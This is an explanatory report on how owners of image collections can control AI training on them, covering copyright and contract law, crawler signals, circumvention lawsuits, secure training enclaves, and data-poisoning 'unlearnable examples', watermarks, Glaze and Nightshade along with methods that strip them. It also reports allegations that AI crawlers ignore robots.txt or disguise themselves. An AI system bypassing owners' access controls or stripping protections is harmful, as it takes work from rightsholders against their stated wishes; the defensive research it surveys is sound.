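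In the leading case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit, in Hamburg for downloading one of his photographs. LAION published a dataset of nearly six billion links to online images with their captions, which image-generation companies used for training. It downloaded the images to check that they matched their captions. Kneschke's photograph was on the website of a picture agency whose terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs.

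In September 2024 the regional court dismissed the claim under the research exception. The court did not consider it relevant that commercial firms could also use the dataset, since LAION had published it free of charge. The judges added, without needing to decide the point, that a reservation in ordinary language might well be machine-readable now that software can interpret it. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION. It held that the general exception covered the download as well, because Kneschke had not shown that technology in 2021 could reliably read and act on a reservation in plain text. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

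For other owners, the date of the download matters. A plain-text reservation that failed for a download in 2021 might succeed for one in 2026, when language models can easily read terms of use. But an owner who relies on plain text has to win an argument about the state of technology, which publishing a standard machine-readable signal avoids.

The Hamburg case also leaves open whether the exception covers training, because LAION copied images to compare them with captions and did not train a model. Developers argue that training extracts correlations and so fits the directive's definition of text and data mining, and the AI Act assumes that the exception can cover it. Some rightsholders reply that the legislature did not have generative models in mind in 2019. A Budapest court referred related questions about Google's chatbot to the EU's Court of Justice in 2025. The Munich court that ruled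 on song lyrics accepted that the exception could cover analysis during training, but not the works that a model memorised.

### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU without adopting the directive's general exception. Section 29A of its copyright statute lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research, and it makes contract terms against such copying unenforceable. Commercial training in the UK therefore generally needs a licence. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception with an opt-out, like the EU's. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against it, and in March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option. The licence requirement applies only to copying in the UK, so developers can easily avoid it by training elsewhere. During its London trial, Getty Images dropped its claim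 about the training of Stable Diffusion because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

### What a contract adds

A contract can require permission where copyright does not, as the ProCD ruling showed. In another case, in 2003, a US federal appeals court enforced a software licence that prohibited reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see how it works), even though copyright law might have allowed it as fair use.

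The wording of a licence affects whether the archive can sue for copyright infringement or only for breach of contract. American courts distinguish a limit on the permission itself from a separate promise about behaviour. A licensee who goes beyond a limit on copying may infringe copyright, while one who breaks a separate promise has usually only breached the contract. For wilful infringement, a copyright owner who registered the work in time can claim up to $150,000 per work without proving a loss. Contract damages usually compensate for an actual loss, and an archive that gave its photographs away for research would struggle to show one.

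Contracts on public websites are much weaker, because the owner has to show that the visitor agreed. Courts generally enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button. They are reluctant to enforce terms that are only linked at the bottom of a page, unless the user had clear notice of them. In January 2024 a California judge held that Meta's terms did not prohibit the scraping company Bright Data from collecting public posts while logged out. A login page therefore gives an owner a better contract claim but reduces the audience.

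A contract does not bind strangers, but someone who persuades a party to break it may commit a separate wrong, interference with contract. Skadden's *In AI Training Case Brought by Thomson Reuters, Court Denies Summary Judgment* (2023) explains that Thomson Reuters also made this claim, alleging that Ross induced LegalEase to breach Westlaw's terms through automated scraping and password sharing. Ross replied that federal copyright law preempts the claim. The Third Circuit's ruling does not settle that argument because the appeal concerned only copyright. A rule against sharing passwords has a fair chance of surviving preemption, because it concerns access and copyright owners have no general right to control access. A bare promise not to copy is more likely to be preempted, for the reasons that divided the courts over ProCD and Reddit's claims.

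The limits are different in the EU. In 2015, in a dispute between the airline Ryanair and a price-comparison site, the Court of Justice held that the owner of a database protected by neither copyright nor the database right may restrict its use by contract. The exceptions to those rights do not limit such a contract. Under the 2019 directive, however, a contract term that prevents a research organisation from mining under Article 3 is unenforceable. The directive does not extend this protection to commercial mining under Article 4, so a data owner can prohibit that by contract.

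### The scraper, the university and the downstream firm

Whether the image company needed permission to train on pictures it scraped from the archive's website depends mostly on copyright. In the United States, the company would argue that training a generative model is a transformative use, and both California rulings support that argument. The archive's best reply would be evidence that it sells pictures and that the company's customers now generate them. If the archive had only ever given its pictures to researchers, it could show little lost income and would have to argue that the company harmed a potential market for training data, as Thomson Reuters did. In the EU, the archive wins if it opted out effectively before the scraping and probably loses if it did not. In the UK, the company needed a licence if it made its copies there.

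If the photographs are out of copyright, the archive would have to rely on copyright in the annotations. *Ross* shows that short editorial notes about public material can qualify. A note such as "Church, about 1910" would not, but a few sentences in which a curator chose what to describe might. The company could avoid the problem by training on the photographs without their annotations, though an image generator would then need captions from somewhere else.

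The archive has a contract claim against the university in all three places if the licence clearly covers models. In Europe and Britain, the archive cannot enforce a term that prevents the university from mining the collection for research the law protects, but it can object when the university turns the result into a commercial product. An American archive has more freedom to prohibit research uses, subject to the preemption argument.

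Rules about permission to train do not apply to the firm that downloaded the finished model, because it did not train the model. Downloading a published file also does not amount to persuading the university to break its promise. The answer could change if the firm had commissioned the model. Ross left the copying of headnotes to LegalEase and its subcontractor, and by the time of the appeal it no longer disputed that the law should treat their copying as its own.

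## Can a dataset be licensed without giving up control of the copies?

An owner who never hands out a copy keeps more control of the data than one who does, although a model trained on the data can still retain some of it. The archive could publish its photographs with machine-readable terms, put them behind a login or a payment page, or keep them on a secure computer and let the university run its training program there. None of these measures changes the photographs. The next section covers altered and encrypted files.

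### Terms that crawlers can read

Crawlers are programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. Since 1994 websites have used a text file, robots.txt, to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. The file lists crawlers by name and parts of the site by address, but it cannot specify what the copies may be used for. The archive can allow search and refuse training only if a company uses a different crawler name for each, as OpenAI does with OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot. French press publishers complained to their competition authority that they had no technical way to let Google index their pages while refusing its generative AI, according to *Copyright Infringement Issues and Mitigations in Data for Training Generative AI* (Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues, 2025). In 2023 Google added a robots.txt name, Google-Extended, that lets a site refuse Google's Gemini models and stay in Search.

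TDMRep, the Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol, closely follows the EU's opt-out rule. A site publishes the value 1 to reserve its mining rights, and can link to a policy that explains how to get a licence. The value covers all text and data mining, so a site cannot use it to distinguish training from use at inference, such as a chatbot reading a page to answer one person's question.

*Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (RSL Collective, 2025) does separate them. Its term "ai-train" covers training and fine-tuning, "ai-input" covers giving content to a model so that it can write an answer, and "search" covers links and short excerpts. An owner can also set limits by type of user and country, or charge per crawl. The archive could permit training by non-commercial users and refuse everything else. If two terms conflict, the prohibition applies. Crawler operators must check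 the terms again after 30 days, unless the owner sets a different period.

The RSL Collective's *The content rights standard for the Internet* lists Cloudflare, Reddit and Yahoo among the supporters of the RSL standard. *RSL — License*, by the news industry's technical body, IPTC, found links to RSL terms in the robots.txt files of only two of 502 publishers, *Bild* and *The Guardian*.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has worked on a smaller vocabulary. The August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has only two categories, training and search. A site that publishes "train-ai=n" refuses only the training of models that generate synthetic content, so a company could still train a classifier on the archive's photographs without going against the preference. The draft doesn't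 cover use at inference. A separate agreement can override the preference, so the archive could refuse training to everyone and still sell a licence to one company.

Even these two categories have been hard to agree on. According to a March 2026 IETF summary, the group's final call for comments ended without consensus, and the chairs then cut the contentious terms. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target date for a proposed standard, but the draft published that month still carried a warning that it did not reflect consensus.

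A signal on a website also does not stay with a picture copied to another site. A photographer whose work appears on somebody else's site depends on that site's operator to publish the right terms. Owners can embed RSL terms in the image file itself, which helps until someone removes them.

### How far crawlers obey

Keller and Thomson write that "preferences are not a security mechanism", and neither is robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge crawlers, reported that AI bots violated robots.txt in about 13 per cent of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3 per cent two quarters earlier. TollBit benefits from a high number, and it sees only its own customers' sites. Researchers at Duke University tested increasingly strict robots.txt rules on their institution's websites in 2025. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and some AI search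 crawlers rarely read the file.

Neither count is much use for measuring bots that pose as ordinary browsers. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the web, accused the AI search company Perplexity of using such bots on sites that had blocked its declared crawlers. Perplexity disputed this.

Compliance with robots.txt may be better in the EU, where a valid opt-out has legal force. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to follow robots.txt when they crawl for training data.

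### Gates

A gate withholds the file until the visitor meets some condition. The simplest gate is a login, which gives the owner an account name and a record that somebody accepted the terms. Hugging Face lets dataset owners gate their repositories, so that visitors must share their username and email address and accept the owner's conditions before downloading. Owners can admit everyone automatically or approve each request by hand. They can also withdraw access later, but that stops only new downloads.

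Medical data usually needs stricter access controls. PhysioNet distributes MIMIC, a database of hospital records from Boston. Researchers who want it must complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement that prohibits them from sharing the records or trying to identify patients. In 2023 PhysioNet warned its users that sending records to online services such as ChatGPT would break the agreement. It cannot see whether a researcher does this on their own laptop, but if it finds out, it can refuse them the next dataset. That penalty matters much more to an academic than to a company that needs the data once.

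Paid crawling applies the same idea to programs. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and testing a system that charges crawlers for each page. The server responds to a crawler's request with the standard code for "payment required" and a price, and sends the page only if the crawler agrees to pay. A crawler can also sign its requests with a cryptographic key so that nobody else can use its name.

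The server can therefore check who is requesting a page and whether they have paid, but not how they use it afterwards, because the same copy can go into a chatbot's answer and later into a training set. Once the crawler has the page, RSL's distinction between training and input depends on the crawler's operator keeping its promise. The archive has the same problem with the university, which passed every check before it sold its product.

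### When is a gate a barrier in law?

Circumvention law gives an owner a claim against someone who bypasses an access control, even if the two never made a contract. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, passed in 1998, prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing means decrypting the work, or otherwise bypassing or disabling the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. The Act also prohibits making or selling tools to defeat copy controls, which limit what people do with a work they can already access, but it doesn't prohibit defeating the controls.

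The publisher Ziff Davis argued that a crawler that ignores robots.txt breaks this rule. It alleged that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use the file, found that compliance hindered its own staff, and then reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the claim twice in December 2025. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* reports that his first ruling compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". Goldman's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* quotes his view that a crawler can reach the page just by "impertinently disregarding the request". Three days later, in *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) refused to let Ziff Davis amend its complaint, because robots.txt has no effect on a bot unless its maker chooses to build in compliance.

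Frankfurt Kurnit's note *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?* identifies breach of contract as the other main theory for enforcing robots.txt. A site owner would have to prove that the crawler's operator agreed to the terms, which is hard for any public website. Sookman notes that Judge Stein also held that copyright law preempts a claim for unjust enrichment over training.

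Systems that block bots have done better in court. Google protects its search results with SearchGuard, which uses hidden browser tests and CAPTCHAs to tell people from programs. Reddit sued Perplexity and SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, for getting round SearchGuard to collect Reddit posts from those results. The defendants argued that SearchGuard could not control access to pages that any person could read. In July 2026 a federal court let two of Reddit's three claims under section 1201 proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge compared the system to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house to residents but not to other visitors. Reddit's licence to Google also mattered, because it restricted use of the posts and required protection against unauthorised access. An archive that lets a partner display its pictures should therefore put a similar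 duty in the partner's licence.

Google did worse in its own suit against SerpApi. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that the judge permanently dismissed the claims over search results with no copyrighted content. The archive has the same weakness if its photographs are out of copyright. Section 1201 would then support an access control around them only if the control also protected something in copyright, such as the annotations.

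According to Chambers, plaintiffs had filed more than twenty lawsuits under section 1201 by May 2026 over the automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data. One concerns Suno, a music generator trained on recordings from YouTube. YouTube lets anyone stream a song but hides the address of the underlying file behind a cipher that changes regularly. The record companies say that Suno defeated the cipher with the software tools YT-DL and YT-DLP. Suno argued that the cipher only prevents copying, since anyone can listen for free. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, Judge Saylor (2026) replied that free access does not settle whether the cipher controls access. A film on DVD normally needs a licensed player to decrypt it, and earlier courts had treated that encryption as an access control even though any buyer could watch the film.

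The judge let the record companies add the claim but did not decide how the cipher and the tools work, and Suno could still win at trial. In autumn 2026, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the video company Runway failed to get similar suits dismissed (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*; Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*).

Judge Saylor also reasoned that someone who enters another person's password does not circumvent the lock, because they use it in the normal way, though without permission. On that reasoning, Thomson Reuters could not have used section 1201 against the password sharing it alleged in the *Ross* dispute. Registering under a false name does not seem to be circumvention either.

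These laws also affect people who are not building models. *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* (Stoltz, 2026), an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that companies use the laws to close off public information that researchers and journalists rely on. This objection is strongest when the company did not write most of what it protects, as with Reddit.

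Other countries have similar laws. The EU's 2001 copyright directive protects measures that restrict copying as well as those that restrict access, so Suno's argument would help it less there. Canada's Copyright Act prohibits circumventing access controls, and news publishers including Postmedia, Torstar, *The Globe and Mail* and The Canadian Press alleged circumvention when they sued Anthropic in an Ontario court on 6 October 2026. *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (Karadeglija, 2026), a report by The Canadian Press itself, describes their allegations that Anthropic breached their websites' terms of service and circumvented measures meant to restrict copying. They say it scraped articles to develop Claude and still does so in response to users' prompts. No court has tested the allegations. If the Ontario court reasons as Judge Stein did, a paywall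 would be a much stronger basis for the circumvention claim than robots.txt.

### Bringing the training to the data

Gates and circumvention law don't restrict a licensee who has already downloaded the files lawfully. To retain control, the owner can keep the data and run the licensee's program on it.

Official statisticians and health services have for years let researchers use data without giving them copies, through secure research environments. In the UK, approved researchers log in to the Office for National Statistics' system and analyse confidential records there, but cannot copy anything out. Staff check each result before releasing it. That check works well for a table of averages but badly for model weights, which nobody can inspect in the same way. GRAIMATTER, a British project, published guidance on this problem in 2022, which included running simulated attacks on a model before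 releasing it.

Companies use data clean rooms to combine data without showing it to each other. Each company loads its records into shared cloud software, which runs only the queries or training jobs that the companies have approved. The protection depends on how they configure the software and on trust in its operator.

Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust. It uses processors that keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs, so the operator of the machine cannot read it. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed report of exactly which software it loaded. A training run on the archive's photographs could go like this:

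1. The archive and the university agree on a training program, including what it may output and who receives the weights. The archive records the program's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The archive encrypts the photographs and uploads them to a cloud provider, but keeps the key.
3. The university starts the program on a protected machine at the provider. The processor calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The graphics processors that do most of the training supply reports of their own.
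4. The archive's key server checks the signatures, compares the fingerprint with the one on record and confirms that the report is fresh. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only the protected machine can open.
5. The program decrypts the photographs inside the machine and trains the model. The provider and the university's staff see only encrypted data.
6. The program encrypts the finished weights for whoever the agreement names, and the machine erases the photographs and the key.

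Step 6 carries out the archive's decision from step 1 about what happens to the weights. If the weights go to the university, it can copy and publish them as before, and the archive again has only its contract and whatever copyright claim it can make against the model. But the archive knows exactly which program used the pictures, and it never handed over the files. If the archive keeps the weights, the university can only send questions to a service that the archive has to run. Alternatively, the program can lock the weights so that they open only inside another protected machine running approved software, and each use then requires permission. A developer who has paid for the computing will probably insist on taking the weights away.

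An attestation report identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless, so the archive still has to read the code. In 2017, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed that a malicious training program can hide training data in a model's weights for someone to extract later, with little effect on the model's accuracy. Even without malicious code, a model can memorise pictures.

The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025 researchers with physical access to an up-to-date Intel server used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with those keys could forge attestations. The archive would therefore be unwise to accept a protected machine in the university's own server room, because the university controls the building and is the party the archive is guarding against.

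A secure machine also does not protect pictures that are available elsewhere. The archive's public website already shows all 200,000 photographs, so the image company has no reason to ask for access to them. The archive would have to replace the photographs on its website with small versions and keep the full-size scans for licensed training, but this would not affect the copies the company already has.

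## Can released data be made useless for unlicensed training?

The archive may want the public to see its photographs at full size, which encrypted files and secure computers do not allow. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to alter pictures so that people can view them normally but models trained on them perform badly. An owner who sells licences also needs a way to reverse the alteration for customers.

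### How unlearnable examples work

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, made such pictures by adding a faint pattern, or noise, to each photograph. Other researchers call this technique an availability attack or data poisoning, because it grew out of sabotage. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) mentions a 2012 experiment in which a single doctored training example disrupted a simple classifier.

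Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the penalty L for wrong answers. Huang and colleagues adjusted the noise towards the same goal:

minimise over θ: (1/N) × Σ [ minimise over δᵢ: L(Φ(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ]

with every number in δᵢ between −ε and +ε

Here δᵢ is the noise added to photograph xᵢ, and the other symbols are as before. Each colour value in a photograph runs from 0 to 255, and Huang and colleagues set ε at 8, so the noise changes no value by more than 8. The inner part finds the noise that brings the current model's answer closest to the correct label. The outer part trains the model on the altered photographs.

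The program trains a model for a few steps on the pictures with their current noise. Then it holds the weights fixed and works out whether slightly raising or lowering each value in each picture would reduce the penalty. It moves each value a little in that direction and cuts back any change beyond the limit. It repeats this until the model labels nearly all the pictures correctly.

The owner then publishes the altered pictures and discards the model. When someone else trains a new model on them, the noise keeps the penalty low from early on. A low penalty produces only small changes in the weights, so the model learns little from the pictures themselves. Suppose every church in the archive's collection carries one faint pattern and every harbour another. A model can label the collection correctly from the patterns without learning what a church looks like. A new photograph of a church has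 no pattern, so the model can only guess.

Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier. Trained on clean pictures, the model labelled about 95 per cent of new ones correctly. Accuracy fell to 19.93 per cent when every training picture had its own added noise, and to 16.42 per cent when all the pictures in a class shared one noise pattern, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

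Researchers still disagree about why the method works so well. The usual explanation is that the noise gives the model a shortcut, a false cue that is easier to learn than the real features. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found this explanation incomplete. Very simple models should depend most on an easy cue, yet they scored over 30 per cent on CIFAR-10 after training on altered pictures, while deep networks fell to 10 per cent. The researchers measured how much the features a network extracts from an altered picture reveal about the features of the clean one. Accuracy tended to fall further when more of this shared information was lost. They then designed noise to reduce the shared information directly, which brought ResNet-18 down to 9.95 per cent, no better than guessing.

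### What happens when only some of the data is protected

These results depend on every training picture having the protective noise. When Huang and colleagues protected 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean, the model reached 86.85 per cent accuracy. A model trained on the clean 20 per cent alone reached 84.30 per cent. The protected pictures added very little, but the clean ones were enough to train a good model.

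If an image company mixes an archive's protected photographs with billions of others, it gains almost nothing from them, and the archive might be content with that. But the company also loses nothing by taking the photographs and has little reason to buy a licence, because its model works and it may never notice that some of the pictures were useless.

Unlearnable noise can stop a model from attaching a label to particular pictures, but the model can still learn general skills from other data. Huang and colleagues added this noise to the photographs of 50 people in a training set of more than 10,000. The resulting system recognised new pictures of those 50 people 16 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for everyone else. A system that judges whether two photographs show the same person still worked well on the 50, because it had learned how to compare faces from all the others.

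### Restoring the data with a key

Unlearnable pictures are as useless to a paying customer as to a scraper. The owner could send customers clean files, or publish one protected copy for everybody and give customers a way to restore it. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Protect the Intellectual Property of Dataset against Unauthorized Use*, proposed a scheme of the second sort, which works like this:

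1. The owner perturbs each clean picture so that a neural network's internal description of it changes. Xue and colleagues chose this type of perturbation because it carries over better from one model to another.
2. The owner hides the clean picture inside the perturbed one. A program divides both into small blocks, pairs them up and transforms them, which produces a picture that looks like the perturbed version.
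3. The program records how it paired and transformed the blocks. It encrypts this record with a secret key, using the standard AES cipher, and writes the result into the last binary digit of the colour values, where people cannot see the difference.
4. The owner publishes the protected pictures and keeps the key on a cloud platform.
5. An authorised user uploads the protected pictures to the platform. The platform decrypts the record, reverses the transformations and returns pictures that are almost identical to the originals.

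Xue and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on clean, protected and restored versions of CIFAR-10 and of ten classes from TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs. They then measured its accuracy on new pictures.

| Training pictures | Clean | Protected | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.21% | 38.23% | 85.86% |
| Ten classes of TinyImageNet | 74.00% | 16.20% | 73.20% |

The model labelled all the protected training pictures correctly but failed on new ones, as one would expect if it had learned a false cue. Training on the restored pictures instead of the originals lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The protection was weaker on CIFAR-10, where an unauthorised user still got a model nearly four times as accurate as guessing.

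The experiments used one architecture, trained from scratch, and did not test attempts to remove the protection. A copier could use a larger network, start with a model that already recognises most objects, or clean the pictures first. The scheme may also fail for honest users, because saving a picture as a JPEG changes the last digits of its colour values. A website that automatically compresses uploads would probably destroy the recovery record.

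Other groups have built similar systems. *Invertible Image Dataset Protection* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for a company whose employees might steal its data. The system slightly alters the images in a way the company can reverse for its own models. *Learnability Lock* (2022) uses a reversible transformation with a key small enough to send easily.

All of these schemes leave a licensee with ordinary pictures after restoration, and the university could pass them on just as it could pass on decrypted files. Jiang and colleagues list this as the drawback of controlling authorisation through the dataset, because the owner cannot trace whoever leaked it.

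### Telling honest users that the data is protected

Publishing altered data puts well-meaning users at risk. A researcher might download the archive's pictures, miss the notice and build a faulty medical or driving system. In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) add a second hidden pattern, a watermark, that lets approved users check whether a picture has been altered.

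In one example, a company, Alice, collects dash-cam video for research on self-driving cars. Alice adds noise and a watermark to part of the collection and publishes it. Bob, a research lab, registers on Alice's website, accepts the terms and receives a secret key and software that checks the watermark to confirm that the files are intact, then removes the noise, for example by subtracting it. Chad, an unapproved user, downloads the same files but cannot train a good model on them. Alice can change the keys every month, but this does not affect files that Bob has already unlocked.

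The key ζ is a list of numbers, one for each colour value in a picture. To check a picture, the software multiplies each colour value by the matching number in the key and adds up the results to get the score ζᵀx. In an ordinary picture, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. The watermark makes small changes that all raise the total, so a marked picture scores higher.

The watermark has to cover enough of the picture to be detectable. If d is the number of colour values in a picture and ε_w is the largest change the watermark may make, the necessary length grows in proportion to √d/ε_w when the owner adds the watermark after the noise. If the owner makes both together and gives each its own part of the picture, the necessary length is proportional only to 1/ε_w². The watermark then leaves less of the picture for the noise, and if it is too long, the pictures become learnable again.

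The experiments on CIFAR-10, where a picture has 3,072 colour values, showed this trade-off. Zhu, Yu and Gao added the watermark to Huang and colleagues' noise and scored detection from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. When they made the watermark and the noise together, a watermark length of 500 gave a detection score of 0.993, and an unlicensed model was only 10 per cent accurate. At 2,000, detection was perfect and the protection still worked. At 2,500, the unlicensed model's accuracy rose to 88.78 per cent. Adding the watermark afterwards avoided this loss of protection but needed a length of about 2,000 for nearly perfect detection.

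The word "provable" in the title means that the key will detect the watermark and that a watermark of the right length will not spoil the noise. It does not cover resistance to removal. When Zhu, Yu and Gao used an image-generating model to clean the pictures, accuracy recovered from about 10 per cent to 84.67 per cent, and detection fell to roughly the level of guessing. They reply that the watermark's warning no longer matters once the harmful noise is gone. That is fair for a researcher who might have used the data by accident, but it does not help Alice, because a capable Chad can remove both the noise and the watermark in one step.

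### Marking the restored copies

*Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in Xue and colleagues' scheme. Someone who steals or buys the key could restore the pictures and redistribute clean copies, so the owner needs a watermark that survives restoration.

Adding noise to watermarked pictures made the watermarks harder to read. In one test, the noise raised the share of misread watermark bits from 0.39 to 7.51 per cent. Wang and colleagues solved this by training two decoders, one for pictures with the noise and one for pictures without it. The owner runs a suspect file through both, and a correct message from either shows that the picture is theirs.

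The owner adds the same noise pattern to every picture in a class, so the licensee needs only one pattern per class. For a picture in class c, the owner publishes the watermarked picture plus the pattern η_c, and the licensee subtracts η_c to recover the watermarked picture.

Wang and colleagues created the noise with ResNet-18 alone and tested it on five different architectures. On a hundred classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, average accuracy fell from 72.78 per cent with clean pictures to 6.76 per cent with protected ones, and restoration brought it back to 72.23 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 90.29, 11.79 and 89.96 per cent. On a commercial training service from the Chinese company Baidu, which does not disclose what models it uses, the noise reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.20 to 16.33 per cent. The decoders misread fewer than 0.3 per cent of the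 bits in a 64-bit message on the ImageNet pictures, with or without the noise. Xue and colleagues tested only one architecture, and these results address that limitation quite well.

The watermark identifies the owner but not the person who leaked the file, because everybody downloads the same public copy. To catch the leaker, the owner has to give each licensee a different mark. An earlier method, the Guided Erasable Adversarial Attack, could do this because it inserts the mark during restoration. Li and colleagues, in their survey of dataset ownership, describe it as able to trace the source of a redistributed copy. But it did badly in Wang and colleagues' comparison, where unlicensed models still averaged 42.35 per cent on the ImageNet pictures and the software misread about a quarter of the bits in restored copies.

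The shared patterns also create a weakness, because anyone who obtains one restored picture can subtract it from the public version and learn the pattern for the whole class. An archive whose clean scans were online for years would have the same problem, since old copies would reveal the patterns approximately. The method also needs pictures sorted into classes, whereas the archive's staff wrote a separate description for each photograph. To prove training, an owner needs a trace in the trained model, not just a watermark in a leaked file.

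### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists worry in particular that others will imitate their style. A few dozen of an illustrator's pictures are enough to fine-tune an open-weight image generator to do this. Copyright generally does not protect a style, so a licence may not help even if the artist can find the person responsible.

Glaze, released in 2023 by a team at the University of Chicago, is free software that artists run on their work before posting it. According to Li and colleagues, it makes small changes to the work that cause a generative model to learn the wrong stylistic features. A realistic charcoal portrait might look unchanged to a person but resemble an abstract painting to the model. A generator fine-tuned on such portraits would produce poor imitations.

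Nightshade, from the same team, alters a picture so that a model detects a different subject in it. A picture captioned "dog" can look like a cat to the model, and a generator trained on enough of these pictures produces cats when asked for dogs. In the team's experiments, fewer than a hundred altered pictures corrupted one such concept in a version of Stable Diffusion. Nightshade therefore mainly makes scraped pictures risky to use, rather than protecting one artist's style. Neither tool has a key that would let a licensee remove the alterations, so an artist who sells a training licence has to deliver the clean files separately.

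Researchers have found effective countermeasures to both Glaze and Nightshade. In 2024 Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr tested Glaze and similar tools with human judges and found that simple, widely available image processing made style imitation work again. The Glaze team released an updated version, but pictures artists had already posted kept the old protection. In 2025 researchers in Britain, Germany and the United States presented LightShed, a program that detects protected pictures and removes much of the protection. It detected 99.98 per cent of pictures treated with Nightshade and also worked on tools it had not been trained on.

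A developer who detects Nightshade in a picture and leaves that picture out of the training set has done what the artist wanted. The protection fails when the developer can easily remove Nightshade and train on the picture anyway.

### The copier can wait

All these methods share a weakness that better noise cannot remove. The owner must choose the noise before publication, and the copier can keep the files until somebody finds a way round it. Huang and colleagues' method assumes that the owner cannot modify the data after release. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) acknowledges that this may put the owner at a disadvantage, especially if the copier knows about the noise. In 2021 Evani Radiya-Dixit, Sanghyun Hong, Carlini and Tramèr raised this as a general objection to tools that protect photographs from facial recognition, because a company that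 has scraped altered portraits only needs to wait for a better model and train again.

Encrypted files face a similar threat, since somebody may one day break the cipher. But cryptographers choose ciphers with a large safety margin, and AES has withstood public attack for more than two decades. Unlearnable noise, by contrast, relies on how current models learn. It also has to leave the picture recognisable to people, so a better method could still learn from the real content.

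Results so far support the objection. In 2021 Huang and colleagues reported that adversarial training, which teaches a model to ignore small changes in its input, raised accuracy on their pictures to 79 per cent. Later researchers designed noise to withstand adversarial training, but it worked only when the training was mild. In 2026 Zhu, Miao and colleagues tested eight types of noise, including their own, against specialised countermeasures, four of which restored accuracy to over 80 per cent for every type. Their own noise was the hardest to remove, but the best countermeasure still reached 86.18 per cent, compared with 94.45 per cent for ordinary training on clean pictures. They suggest that this weakness may be intrinsic to unlearnable examples.

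Wang and colleagues' noise can also be weakened. JPEG compression, which many websites apply to every picture, raised the average accuracy of models trained on protected CIFAR-10 pictures from about 11 to 63.53 per cent. When they designed the noise to allow for compression, the figure fell to 39.12 per cent, but strong adversarial training still raised it to 45.84 per cent. Work on removing such protection continues, as in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (October 2026). *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (August 2026), a survey, lists a paper on the vulnerability of unlearnable examples to pretraining. This vulnerability matters commercially because most developers now start from a pretrained model, and a model that can already recognise a church relies less on a false cue. Li and colleagues criticise the whole field because its methods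 largely assume an adversary who does not adapt.

### Is imperfect protection still worth having?

A common reply is that protection only has to make copying more expensive than buying a licence, which Nightshade's makers say is their aim. Zhu, Miao and colleagues note that advanced countermeasures also reduce the accuracy of models trained on clean pictures, so a developer who applies them to every picture as a precaution loses some accuracy. In their tests, one countermeasure that worked against every type of noise lowered this accuracy from 94.45 to 82.71 per cent. Another lowered it only to 93.29 per cent and still restored accuracy on Huang and colleagues' pictures to 91.42 per cent.

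With costs like these, the argument is weak against a large developer. At a dollar per photograph, the image company can save $200,000 by cleaning the archive's pictures instead of licensing them. It can also detect which pictures need cleaning and clean only those. The argument is stronger against someone imitating an illustrator at home, who may give up after a few poor results, although free removal tools weaken it.

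Protecting the data also takes the owner computing time. Zhu, Miao and colleagues needed about 3.6 hours to make noise for a collection the size of CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels across. Wang and colleagues needed ten days on a powerful home graphics card to run a rival method on 130,000 larger pictures. The archive could do that once but might not want to repeat it for every new version, particularly since the old copies would remain in circulation.

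Temporary protection can still be useful if the data loses value quickly. A sports agency earns most of its money from a photograph within days, so noise that stays effective for a year may protect most of the photograph's value. The archive's pictures will be about as valuable in ten years as they are now, so the image company loses little by waiting until the noise no longer works.

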